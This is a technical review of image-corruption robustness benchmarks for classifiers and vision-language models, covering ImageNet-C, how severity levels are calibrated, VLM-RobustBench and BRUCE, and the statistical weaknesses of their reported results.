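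The next table compares their balanced sets with ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, which measures how often predictions change under slight perturbations. The last column gives the range those two benchmarks cover.

| Natural test set | One corruption from each category | Three from each category | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56–0.64 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.44–0.57 |
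| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.51–0.64 |
| ObjectNet | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81–0.82 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.70 |

The balanced sets predicted losses on artwork, sketches and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A better than the two existing benchmarks did. Both existing benchmarks were clearly better on ImageNetV2 and slightly better on ObjectNet. Laugros and colleagues don't know why ImageNetV2 goes against the general trend. On this evidence, a team whose real images are ordinary photographs from a new source has no reason to replace ImageNet-C with a balanced set.

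The improvement in the average is also small for a sample of 21 models. At that size, a single correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89. Comparing benchmarks on the same models removes some of that uncertainty, but a difference of 0.05 could still easily depend on which models the researchers included.

All these correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, who found almost no relationship between average corruption robustness and robustness on ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of clean accuracy, while Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy. Laugros and colleagues say their models have comparable clean accuracies, but the 21 models include ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, whose clean accuracies differ by about six points in Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures. Some of the high correlations may therefore arise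 because models with higher clean accuracy tend to lose less accuracy on every test.

### Dropping redundant transformations

A team can use the overlap score to shorten its list before running the full evaluation. It should first remove corruptions that barely affect an ordinary network. In 2019, Laugros and colleagues dropped JPEG compression and quantisation because their network kept more than 97% of its accuracy under both. Such corruptions also make the score unreliable. If training on a corruption improves robustness to it by only one point, random variation of one point can change that corruption's half of the formula from 0 to 1.

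Next, the team trains one network on clean images and one on each remaining corruption, including those of the benchmark it wants to extend. Ten new corruptions and ImageNet-C's 15 would require 26 networks. Laugros and colleagues trained 30 networks on the smaller version of ImageNet in two weeks with one graphics processor. A team that lacks the resources for this can avoid training by running existing models on every corruption and correlating their accuracy losses, as in the check with 21 models.

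The two halves of the score are worth looking at separately. Ratios of 0.8 and 0 have the same average as ratios of 0.5 and 0.3, which is 0.4, but they call for a different decision. If training on the 3D version of a blur nearly solves the flat version, but not the other way around, the team should keep the 3D version and drop the flat one.

Laugros and colleagues first suggested adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already included. Their later results support a looser rule, since three corruptions from each category predicted natural shifts slightly better than one. Having unequal numbers of corruptions across categories did more harm than having similar corruptions within a category. A team can therefore keep several similar corruptions, average the results within each category, and then average the categories, so that four blurs don't count four times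 as much as one occlusion.

A corruption with a low overlap score can still be useless to a factory if it doesn't resemble the faults its cameras produce. When two corruptions overlap, the team should keep the one that looks more like its own camera's faults.

Salt-and-pepper noise and random pixel dropout are the obvious pair to check for overlap in Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, because both alter scattered single pixels with the same five probabilities. If they overlap as much as the noises did in 2019, the team could drop one and lose little. Lost scan lines should stay, because no other set in the table includes them.

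## Whether severity levels mean the same thing across tests

How much two corruptions overlap can depend on how strong they are, and a severity level is a poor measure of strength. "Severity 3" is the third entry in each corruption's list of program settings, and nothing in the program makes those entries do equal damage. In ImageNet-C, it means a standard deviation of 0.18 for Gaussian noise and a disc with a radius of six pixels for defocus blur.

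### Measuring the damage with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Becker and colleagues measured the effect of these settings by comparing the corrupted photographs from their object-detection tests with the originals, using the image-similarity metrics PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

This formula turns a PSNR value back into a typical pixel error $e$ (the square root of the MSE) on the usual 0–255 scale:

$$e=255\times10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$$

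At severity level 3, Gaussian noise changes pixel values more than three times as much as JPEG compression does. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) falls by about 6 dB each time the root-mean-square pixel error doubles. Gaussian noise at this level has a PSNR of 15.8 dB, which gives an error of $255\times10^{-0.79}$, or about 41 on a scale of 0 to 255. JPEG compression has a PSNR of 26.7 dB, which gives an error of about 12.

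LPIPS passes both images through a neural network, usually one trained to classify photographs, and measures the distance between the internal features the network produces for each. It is 0 for identical images, unlike SSIM, which is 1, and rises as the images diverge.

The metrics can disagree about which corruption is worse. By PSNR, the mildest fog (13.9 dB) does almost as much damage as Gaussian noise at level 4 (13.1 dB). By LPIPS, the same fog (0.21) is milder than even the weakest noise (0.33). *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) offers a likely reason. A good classifier should ignore overall changes in lighting, so a metric built from a classifier's features reacts weakly to fog and low contrast. The paper also converts corruptions to a common scale by finding how much Gaussian noise gives the same metric value. That amount depends on the metric,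 and for fog it is lower under LPIPS than under multi-scale SSIM.

SSIM values from different papers may not be comparable. For Gaussian noise at level 3, Becker and colleagues' figures imply an SSIM of 0.97, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.34. Different photographs can't explain a gap that large, so the two teams probably calculated SSIM with different settings. Their PSNR figures are closer, at 15.8 and 18.4 dB. Some of the PSNR difference may arise because Zhang and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C files, where JPEG compression has smoothed away a little of the noise.

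### Scales that stall, go backwards or share only a name

These are some of Becker and colleagues' PSNR measurements, in decibels:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Saturation | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
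| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C version | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur, image-quality version | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |

Saturation in ImageNet-C is milder at level 3 than at level 2, because the program removes colour at levels 1 and 2 and adds it at levels 3 to 5. Elastic distortion is milder at level 3 than at level 1, because the first two levels move large parts of the picture further. Both reversals appear whether severity is measured with PSNR or LPIPS.

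The Gaussian blur in the last row comes from the image-quality set. Its level 1 leaves the picture effectively unchanged (Becker and colleagues assign 50 dB to identical images), and its levels 3 and 4 match levels 1 and 2 of the ImageNet-C version. The difference is even larger for motion blur, where the strongest setting in the image-quality set has the same PSNR, 23.8 dB, as the mildest in ImageNet-C. A paper that reports good accuracy "under motion blur at severity 5" may therefore have used a test that another team would call severity 1.

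Measurements like these can also reveal bugs. In the image-quality set, JPEG compression at level 5 has a PSNR of 0.5 dB, which means a typical pixel error of about 241 out of 255. JPEG compression doesn't cause errors that large, so the code almost certainly has a bug.

A small change in PSNR can accompany a large change in difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of the concept-based classifier DCBM fell from 56% in the mildest fog to 28% in the strongest, while PSNR dropped by only about 2 dB. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) also found that fog's appearance changes little between levels. DCBM's accuracy was 54% under the mildest Gaussian noise, almost the same as in the mildest fog, although the fog changed pixel values about three times as much. Even at low severity, blur can hurt vision-language models.

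### How the choice of strength can reverse a ranking

An average over corruptions depends on how strong the test's designers made each one. Suppose two models and AlexNet have these accuracies, in percent (all the numbers are invented):

| | Mild noise | Strong noise | Mild blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74 | 60 | 66 | 36 |
| Model B | 70 | 42 | 70 | 56 |
| AlexNet | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

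Two teams can both truthfully report that they tested noise and blur at level 3, yet recommend different models. Suppose one team's level 3 is strong noise and mild blur, and model A averages 63% while model B averages 56%. If the other team's level 3 is mild noise and strong blur, A might average 55% and B 63%.

In this example, the better model still differs between the two tests after we divide each model's errors by AlexNet's, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do. Model A scores better on the first test (51 against 57, where lower is better), and model B scores better on the second (49 against 57).

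Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops a corruption from dominating the average just because every model makes many errors on it. This would fully correct for differences in strength if all models' errors rose in proportion to AlexNet's. But models differ in which corruptions cause them the most errors, and rescaling can't show how a model would have done at an untested strength. The division also comes after the errors at the five levels are added up, so it doesn't correct for uneven spacing between them. If four of the five levels are severe, the score mostly reflects performance under severe corruption.

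The problem affects real models too. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the five levels with a continuous scale. They used Hu and colleagues' measure of visual change, which runs from 0 to 1. They drew program settings at random, sorted the resulting images by visual change, fitted a smooth accuracy curve $s(v)$, and took the area under it:

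$$\hat{\mathcal R}=\int_0^1 s(v)\,dv$$

For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions studied, the benchmark's images cover only 33% to 59% of the full range of visual change. Almost all of its Gaussian noise images have a visual change above 0.5. On those images, a ResNet-50 trained only on restyled photographs outperforms one trained on both restyled and ordinary photographs, but it does worse over the full range.

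Shen and colleagues treat the gaps in ImageNet-C as a source of bias. That is fair if a user expects every degree of damage equally often, since the area under the curve weights them equally. But the full range includes nearly clean images, so averaging over it puts more weight on clean accuracy. Someone who mainly cares about heavy noise might reasonably prefer the ImageNet-C ranking. Shen and colleagues note that the weights could change with the application, for example to favour heavy snow for a system used in the Arctic. The accuracy curve is more useful than either average because readers can apply their own weights.

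### Matching strengths by image similarity

The easiest way to set strengths is to choose a target value on a similarity metric and adjust each corruption to reach it. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their custom faults this way. Kar and colleagues took a similar approach with SSIM. When a 3D corruption had a 2D counterpart, they set each level so that the average SSIM over all images matched the counterpart's. They kept the remaining corruptions within a similar SSIM range.

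A single SSIM target doesn't suit every kind of corruption. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for models that estimate motion and depth, uses an SSIM of 0.7 for colour changes, blur, weather and loss of quality, but 0.2 for noise. Its designers chose these values by eye, with a lower one for noise because noise reduces SSIM a great deal before it looks as bad as the other corruptions. In a small follow-up study of five corruptions, viewers agreed with the chosen strengths in 87% of 140 comparisons.

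There is also little reason to expect images of equal quality to be equally difficult for a model. In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, Drenkow and Unberath (2025) scored every ImageNet-C image with four quality metrics that don't need the clean original, then tried to predict from each score whether a classifier would label the image correctly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the metrics reached only 0.48 to 0.60. Using another classifier's confidence as the quality score raised the result to between 0.73 and 0.85.

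Drenkow and Unberath also give a formal argument, but it is less convincing than their experiment. It shows that quality and accuracy are independent once the image is fixed, but they could still rise and fall together across different images. The experiment didn't include PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, which compare each image with its original and might do better. Still, the scores that best predicted what is hard for classifiers in the experiment came from classifiers. Calibrating a test with such scores is circular, because the test inherits the blind spots of the models it is supposed to evaluate.

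### Matching strengths by human recognition

Defining severity levels by human recognition avoids that circularity and gives them a meaning non-specialists can understand, such as "the point where people start to make mistakes". Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted images from 7,718 online participants, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. For every corruption, human accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster past a turning point, which for noise was a visual change of about 0.8.

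The turning point differs between corruptions, so equal visual change doesn't guarantee equal difficulty for people either. A team that wants to match strengths by human recognition has to measure recognition for each kind of corruption. A full experiment used 2,000 images with five people per image and took about five and a half hours of answering. But Shen and colleagues found that people's accuracy curves for Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise were statistically indistinguishable, so one set of human answers could serve for all four. Five kinds of blur formed another such group.

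Corruptions grouped as equally hard for people can still differ in difficulty for networks. Under very strong noise, for example, networks did better when the noise was uniform than when it was Gaussian, although people did about equally well on both. The method also covers only changes that visual information fidelity can measure, which excludes geometric changes such as warping. Its results depend on how long people can view each image. *LAION-C*, for example, allowed 2.5 seconds per image in its own human experiment.

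### Matching strengths by a model's accuracy

A team can instead adjust each corruption until a reference model makes a chosen number of errors. Mintun and colleagues did this with an ordinary ResNet-50 when they built ImageNet-C-bar. The method suited their aim of comparing training methods at equal baseline difficulty.

The method works less well as a general definition of strength, because the match may hold only for the reference model and its test images. In Zhang and colleagues' results on ImageNet, DCBM has nearly the same accuracy under patch masking at level 5 (47%) as under motion blur at level 2 (48%). On the bird photographs, its accuracy is 48% under the same motion blur but only 16% under the same masking. A team that had matched the two corruptions on ImageNet would have made masking much harder than blur in a test on birds, even with the same kind of model and the same image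 encoder.

### Matching strengths to field conditions

For a team with a particular product, the best reference for severity is the damage its cameras actually record. *CrowdCC* similarly bases its limits on synthetic rain and snow on labelled photographs of real weather. *RoboDepth* (2023), a benchmark for models that estimate distance from images, compares the distribution of pixel values in simulated weather and lighting with the distribution in real corrupted images. The comparison starts from clean images chosen to avoid other differences, such as a change of sensor.

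This check can catch fog that is far too bright or a night scene that isn't dark enough. But a distribution of pixel values doesn't include where in the picture those values occur, so fog that wrongly covers near and distant cars equally could still pass. Collecting the real images takes the most work, and strengths that suit one camera or climate may be wrong for another.

None of these methods makes level 3 mean the same thing for every corruption and every model. For a pipeline built for one use, field measurements are worth the effort because they address the team's question. A general benchmark has no single setting to measure, but a similarity metric is good enough for spacing the levels within one corruption, as long as nobody treats equal scores across corruptions as equal difficulty.

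### When a corruption removes the answer

A corruption is supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, but at high strengths it can erase the evidence for that answer. *SwordBench* leaves out ImageNet-C's severity 5 for this reason. If the object is no longer visible, a wrong prediction is weak evidence about the model, and a correct one may come from the background or a lucky guess.

It isn't clear how much of severity 5 has this problem, because Shen and colleagues report human accuracy by visual change and not by ImageNet-C's severity levels. They do show that it varies by corruption, since the benchmark's defocus blur never exceeds a visual change of 0.8, while much of its noise is in the upper half of the scale. Images that people fail to recognize may also still contain usable information. Under Gaussian noise with a visual change above 0.85, the three best networks were more accurate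 than people.

In object detection, labels can become wrong even when every object is easy to see. Becker and colleagues, for example, applied elastic distortion without moving the bounding boxes to match. The severity scale for this distortion is reversed, with the largest shifts at levels 1 and 2, so the supposedly mild levels probably have the least accurate boxes.

Whether a corrupted image can still be labelled correctly also depends on how fine the categories are. A teapot is recognisable without colour, but two bird species may be hard to tell apart if they differ mainly in colour. Similarly, a patch can hide the bill that identifies a bird's species while leaving it recognisable as a bird. A corruption setting that is valid for ImageNet can therefore be invalid for a more specialised dataset.

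A team can check its strongest levels as *LAION-C* did, by having people label the images and by fine-tuning a model. If people and the fine-tuned model both do little better than guessing, the images can't reliably separate good models from bad ones, and the team should lower the strength or report that level separately from the average.

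## Whether tests made for classifiers carry over to vision-language models

Vision-language models answer a question about each picture, so whether a corruption is harmless depends on the question. A mirrored picture of a kitchen still shows a kitchen, but the answer to "Is the kettle to the left of the sink?" changes.

### What changes when a model answers questions

Unlike an ImageNet classifier, which receives only an image, a vision-language model also receives a question, often with a few possible answers, and can sometimes guess from the wording alone. Random guessing gets 27.57% of the questions right on MMBench, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about images, so *ChEF* (2023), an early framework for evaluating vision-language models, measured how corruption affected accuracy above the guessing level.

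Vision-language models also handle image size differently. Some shrink every picture to a fixed size, such as 448 × 448 pixels, while others cut a large picture into tiles and keep more of its detail. Shrinking a large photograph removes fine detail anyway, so a slight blur beforehand may not affect the first kind of model, but it removes detail that the second kind would have used.

That detail matters more for some tasks than others. Heavy blur can leave an object recognisable but make a small number in a chemical formula unreadable.

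### The design of VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues built VLM-RobustBench (March 2026) for question answering. Of its 49 transformations, 42 come in three strengths and seven, including flips and colour inversion, are either on or off, which gives 133 settings in total.

They tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. The main results cover the nine models that had to answer with a single letter. The other two write out their reasoning first.

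Saxena and colleagues took their questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on what is visible, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder, ten-option questions in subjects from music to pharmacy. They used a fifth of each set, or 869 and 532 questions, to keep the number of runs manageable. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (2025), using 8.4% of the questions cut one model's run from 75 hours to 6.3.

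### Which transformations did the most damage

Mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy on MMBench by an average of 8.1 percentage points, but reducing brightness to a tenth of its original level lowered it by only 1.6. A separate table gives a drop of 4.0 for the Qwen models under the same darkening, which looks like an error because only about 3% of their answers changed from right to wrong. The largest drop was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B under strong upsampling (enlarging the picture). Strong elastic distortion, which stretches patches of the picture, lowered accuracy by up to 28.8 points.

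These are the average drops on MMBench by model family, in percentage points:

| Transformation | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, strong | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic distortion, strong | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.5 |
| Zoom blur, strong | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Pixelation, strong | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Shot noise, strong | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
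| Frosted-glass blur, mild | 7.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| Frosted-glass blur, strong | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

Strong JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point. Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that this fragility arises because most image encoders cut the picture into small square patches. Warping or resampling disturbs the patterns inside each patch, whereas darkening leaves them in place.

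This is plausible, but several results have simpler possible explanations. Enlarging a picture doesn't remove anything from it, so a 30-point loss is surprising. Shrinking the picture to 15% of its size, which destroys detail, lowered the four families' scores by only 5 to 10 points. The published settings for upsampling list only the enlargement factor. If the program crops the enlarged picture back to its original size, a sixfold enlargement leaves 1/36 of the scene, and the models fail because most of the picture is missing.

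The reversed scale for frosted-glass blur may also come from the program. This corruption blurs the picture and shuffles nearby pixels, but the listed settings change only the amount of blur. If the shuffling stays the same, extra blur would smooth away some of the speckle from the shuffling, making the "mild" version the harshest.

The contrast with noise also depends on the chosen strengths. The strongest Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench has a standard deviation of 0.10, between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C, so the results don't show that these models can cope with heavy noise.

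Flips and colour inversion change the correct answers to some questions about position and colour, so a model may lose points for describing the altered picture accurately. Flipping the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting the colours by 10.1, and mirroring it by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues interpret the first drop as a sign that models are strongly biased towards upright images, but changed answers may account for some of it. A fair test would remove the affected questions or correct their answers.

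### Visual gain and relative corruption error

To find out how much a model relies on the picture, Saxena and colleagues also ask every question without it. Visual gain is the difference this makes to accuracy:

$$\mathrm{VG}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy with the unaltered picture and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}$ is accuracy with no picture. The relative corruption error, or RCE, is the share of that gain that a corruption removes:

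$$\mathrm{RCE}_{c,s}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{c,s}}{\mathrm{VG}}\times100\%$$

$\mathrm{Acc}_{c,s}$ is accuracy under corruption $c$ at strength $s$. An RCE of 100% means the corrupted picture is no more useful than no picture, and a higher value means it is worse than none.

Qwen3-VL-8B answers 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with the picture and 42.0% without it, so its visual gain is 48.2 points. Strong upsampling lowers its accuracy by 30.2 points, to 60.0%. This drop is only a third of the model's original accuracy, but the RCE is 63% because it measures the drop as a share of the visual gain (30.2 / 48.2).

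*ChEF*'s baseline corrects only for random guessing, while visual gain also corrects for what models can infer from clues in the text. Those clues let the nine models average about 41% on MMBench without any pictures, well above the 27.57% expected from random guessing. The average visual gain is 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Small drops on MMMU-Pro are therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the images added little accuracy that corruption could remove.

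RCE can also change how models rank. Saxena and colleagues also calculated a version of ImageNet-C's mean corruption error on MMBench, using Gemma 3 instead of AlexNet as the baseline. Qwen3-VL-8B ranks second of nine models on that score, which largely follows clean accuracy, but fourth on mean RCE.

### Why one model has a negative score

On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B has a mean RCE of −6.8%, which would mean that corrupting the pictures helped. Its visual gain on this benchmark is only 7.1 points, so −6.8% is an average improvement of about half a point, or two or three questions out of 532.

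Luck could easily account for that. All 133 settings are compared with the same clean score, so if the model happened to get two or three more clean questions wrong than usual, every setting would look better by that amount. Such a shift could explain why the model's accuracy was above the clean score in 74% of the settings.

Saxena and colleagues take the negative score as confirmation that the model hardly uses the pictures in this test. The small visual gain supports that conclusion, but the negative score adds little evidence. The same model loses 7.4 points under either strong upsampling or strong elastic distortion, so it does use the pictures to some extent. Those two drops give an RCE of 104%. Saxena and colleagues call the corruptions "truly adversarial" because this figure is above 100%, but the excess over 100% amounts to 0.3 points, or one or two questions.

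### How large the sampling error is

With 869 questions, an accuracy of 88% has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.2 points. With 532 questions, an accuracy of 35% has a margin of ±4.1. The margin for a drop is usually smaller, because the model answers the same questions before and after corruption. Only questions that change between right and wrong matter:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{h+g-(h-g)^2}{n}}$$

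Here $h$ is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, $g$ is the share that go from wrong to right, and $n$ is the number of questions. The drop is $h-g$, and its 95% margin is about twice the standard error, SE. Putting the average values of $h$ and $g$ from VLM-RobustBench into the formula gives these typical margins for one model:

| Questions and strength | Right to wrong, % | Wrong to right, % | Margin with 869 or 532 questions | Margin with 853 or 324 questions |
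|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, mild | 1.8 | 1.1 | ±1.1 points | ±1.1 points |
| MMBench, strong | 6.3 | 1.8 | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| MMMU-Pro, mild | 2.2 | 1.7 | ±1.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| MMMU-Pro, strong | 4.5 | 2.8 | ±2.3 points | ±2.9 points |

The last column is there because the published percentages don't fit the stated numbers of questions. On MMMU-Pro, for example, the drops come in steps of about 0.31 points, which is one question in 324. With the stated 532 questions, each step would be 0.19 points.

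The large drops under upsampling, elastic distortion and mild frosted-glass blur are far outside these margins, but smaller differences are much less certain. Saxena and colleagues call a drop of up to one point "benign" and a drop of one to three points "mild", but for a single model the one-point boundary is within the margin of error. The tiny gains they report under slight noise or brightness changes are also within it, and they don't draw strong conclusions from those. There is also no good evidence that flipping a picture upside down (a 10.3-point drop) is worse than inverting its colours (10.1).

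Sampling error also weakens one of the paper's main arguments, that more severe corruption often isn't harder for models. In 30% of model-corruption pairs on MMBench, and 56% on MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell more at a weaker setting than at the next stronger one. Saxena and colleagues say this can't be sampling variance because they fixed the random seeds. Fixing the seeds controls the random pattern added to each picture, but the results still depend on which few hundred questions were chosen.

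If a corruption has no real effect, its three drops differ only by chance and will be in rising order one time in six. Most harmless corruptions would therefore count as violations, unless their drops were tied. About half of the strong settings on MMMU-Pro lower the score by no more than one point, so a high violation rate is unsurprising. Frosted-glass blur is better evidence that the order is wrong, because its scale is reversed in several families.

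### BRUCE and the newer commercial models

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, tested seven models on chemistry and mathematics questions. They used four corruptions (Gaussian blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping to the centre), each at four strengths. In a second test they removed a growing part of the picture from the top, bottom, left or right. These are the accuracies on ScienceQA-Chemistry:

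| Model | Clean, % | Average under the four corruptions, % | Average when cropped from one side, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1 | 84.0 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
| ChemVLM-8B | 77.7 | 73.7 | 42.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5 | 43.6 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0 | 53.5 | 18.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 39.4 | 39.4 | 46.9 |

Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of transformations. InternVL2.5-8B loses only one point of accuracy on average under the four corruptions, but loses half its accuracy under cropping from one side. GPT-4.1 has the same clean accuracy and does worse under the corruptions, but scores 27 points higher under the cropping.

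The figures for the newest models are hard to trust. Claude Opus 4.7 scores ten points higher with part of the picture missing than with all of it. On another chemistry set, MMJEE, it gets none of the clean questions right but 13.6% of the cropped ones. Rehman and Shafique argue that this isn't an implementation error because repeated runs gave the same result, but a fault in the prompt or in the code that extracts the answers would also repeat. Gemini's clean scores don't match the number of questions implied by the other models' scores, so it may have been tested on a different sample.

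The samples are also small. Most of the clean scores are consistent with samples of 46 questions for MMJEE, 94 for ScienceQA-Chemistry and 540 for the mathematics set, MathVista. With 46 questions, the MMJEE scores of 21.7% for GPT-4.1 and 13.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B would represent ten and six correct answers.

BRUCE also has a summary score, the Robustness Corruption Index, which averages up to four signals: the relative loss of accuracy, the change in how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, the loss of variety in its answers, and a weighted rate at which right answers become wrong. LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy doesn't change under the four corruptions, yet its index is 0.18, worse than GPT-4.1's 0.10, so the index is best read alongside plain accuracy.

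### Blur on compressed models

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its parameters compressed to four bits each, and SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters. Both are small enough to run on local devices. The robustness test applied a single Gaussian blur to 100 images that both models had handled correctly when clean. Each model got 97 right after blurring, a drop of three percentage points with a 95% interval of 0 to 7.

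A real difference of a few points would be easy to miss with 100 images, so the result doesn't establish that the two models are equally robust. It also gives little support to the idea that cutting pictures into tiles, as Qwen does, makes a model more robust to blur than using a fixed input size, because the two models differ in too many other ways.

Erol also ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the four-bit compression. This version got 97 of the 100 images right both before and after blurring, while the compressed version fell from 100 to 97. Erol concludes that compression added three points of sensitivity to blur. But the images were chosen because the compressed version had answered them correctly, so its score before blurring had to be 100. The apparent effect of compression may come entirely from this selection.

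According to the same paper, MMRobust-Bench covers 14 corruptions and seven sets of questions, and its results show only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy. The paper's reference lacks the detail needed to locate the study, so this finding shouldn't carry much weight.

### Where the tests agree and where they don't

Across the tests, many ordinary corruptions lower scores by only a few points at the strengths used. The results also suggest that models with similar clean accuracy can differ in robustness, and that a larger model isn't always more robust. In VLM-RobustBench, for example, Qwen3-VL-4B has a lower mean RCE on MMBench than the larger InternVL3.5-14B (3.9% against 6.0%).

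Different corruptions give very different impressions of how fragile vision-language models are overall. *ChEF* found that image corruptions had a relatively minor effect, and a team that tested only JPEG compression and light noise would probably agree. One that tested upsampling, elastic distortion or one-sided cropping would conclude that the same kinds of model fail badly. The results differ partly because some corruptions remove more of the information the model needs.

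A broader list of corruptions makes a team less likely to miss a weakness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose 33 for *R-Bench* by following an image from the user's camera to the model. But a longer list doesn't help when a corruption changes the correct answer or when a model can guess the answer without the image. Corruption code written for classifiers can still be useful for vision-language models, as long as researchers check that each question keeps its answer and measure accuracy without the picture. An ImageNet-C score can't replace this testing, because it includes neither the questions nor the part of the model that answers them.

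### Reasoning models and the latest releases

None of these studies gives reliable results for the strongest models available in late 2026. A later version of VLM-RobustBench, presented at ICML 2026, tests 15 models, and Saxena and colleagues report the same main results as in the earlier version. It includes the commercial GPT-5.4-mini, but that is a small model. BRUCE tests Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but its results for them are too doubtful to rely on. *LAION-C* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old.

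The March results may not apply to newer models that reason at length before answering. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to answer MMMU-Pro with a single letter, corruption lowered its accuracy by an average of only about half a point. When Saxena and colleagues told the same model to think step by step, its clean accuracy rose from 35.2% to 42.0%, but the average drop grew to 3.1 points. The separate "Thinking" version reached 50.0% on clean images and lost an average of 3.8 points under corruption.

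The Thinking version probably loses more under corruption because reasoning lets it get more from the picture in the first place. Under strong upsampling, it fell to 26.9% and the single-letter version fell to 26.2%, so the Thinking version lost nearly all of its 15-point advantage.

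## What a new pipeline costs and how to keep its results comparable

The vision-language tests use different questions, corruptions and strengths, so readers can't meaningfully compare a 3-point drop on one with a 5-point drop on another. Any team that writes its own pipeline has the same problem. A few easy precautions reduce it, but the team has to take most of them before running the first model.

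### What a builder gives up

A team that builds a new pipeline most obviously loses the use of published scores. A team that runs the standard ImageNet-C test can compare its model with many others without running any of them. It doesn't need to run AlexNet either, because *VITA* (2022) lists AlexNet's average error on each of the 15 corruptions, which the mCE formula divides by. A new corruption has no such published figure. Hendrycks and Dietterich accept any baseline, so a team could run AlexNet on its own corruptions, but it would still have no other models' scores to compare with.

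The builder also gives up code that other people have checked. When Becker and colleagues measured a set of image-quality distortions, "jitter" had a PSNR of 10.8 dB at all five levels, so the levels were effectively the same. "Linear contrast change" went from 0.9 dB at level 2 to 37.4 dB at level 3 and back to 0.9 dB at level 4, so it barely changed the picture at level 3 but wrecked it at the levels on either side. The bug may be in how their software calls the original functions. A team can catch errors like these by plotting PSNR against severity for a few dozen images, but it has to do this check itself.

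Third, a new pipeline loses protection against choosing corruptions after seeing the results. Using only part of a benchmark is fine if the reasons don't depend on the scores. *Know What You do not Know* (2025), which studies how well vision-language models state their own uncertainty, uses three of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. It uses only Gaussian noise from the noise group because the noises have similar effects, defocus blur because motion and zoom blur might change a picture's meaning, and JPEG compression because models are sure to encounter it.

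*SwordBench* uses Gaussian and shot noise in its later experiments because those two consistently lowered accuracy. The paper discloses this, and the choice suits a study that needs a harmful corruption, but the results can't be used to estimate how much a typical corruption affects accuracy.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures show that the choice of corruptions can reverse a ranking. On the full benchmark, VGG-19 with batch normalisation beats ResNet-18, with an mCE of 81.6 against 84.7. Going by the rounded scores, however, ResNet-18 does better on 33 of the 455 possible sets of three from the 15 corruptions, so a team that picks three at random has a 7% chance of reversing the ranking. A team that looks at the scores first can put ResNet-18 ahead by choosing frosted-glass blur, elastic distortion and pixelation, then describe them as a test of damaged local detail.

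Readers can notice when a paper leaves out 12 of ImageNet-C's corruptions, but they don't see which corruptions a team tried and dropped from a custom pipeline.

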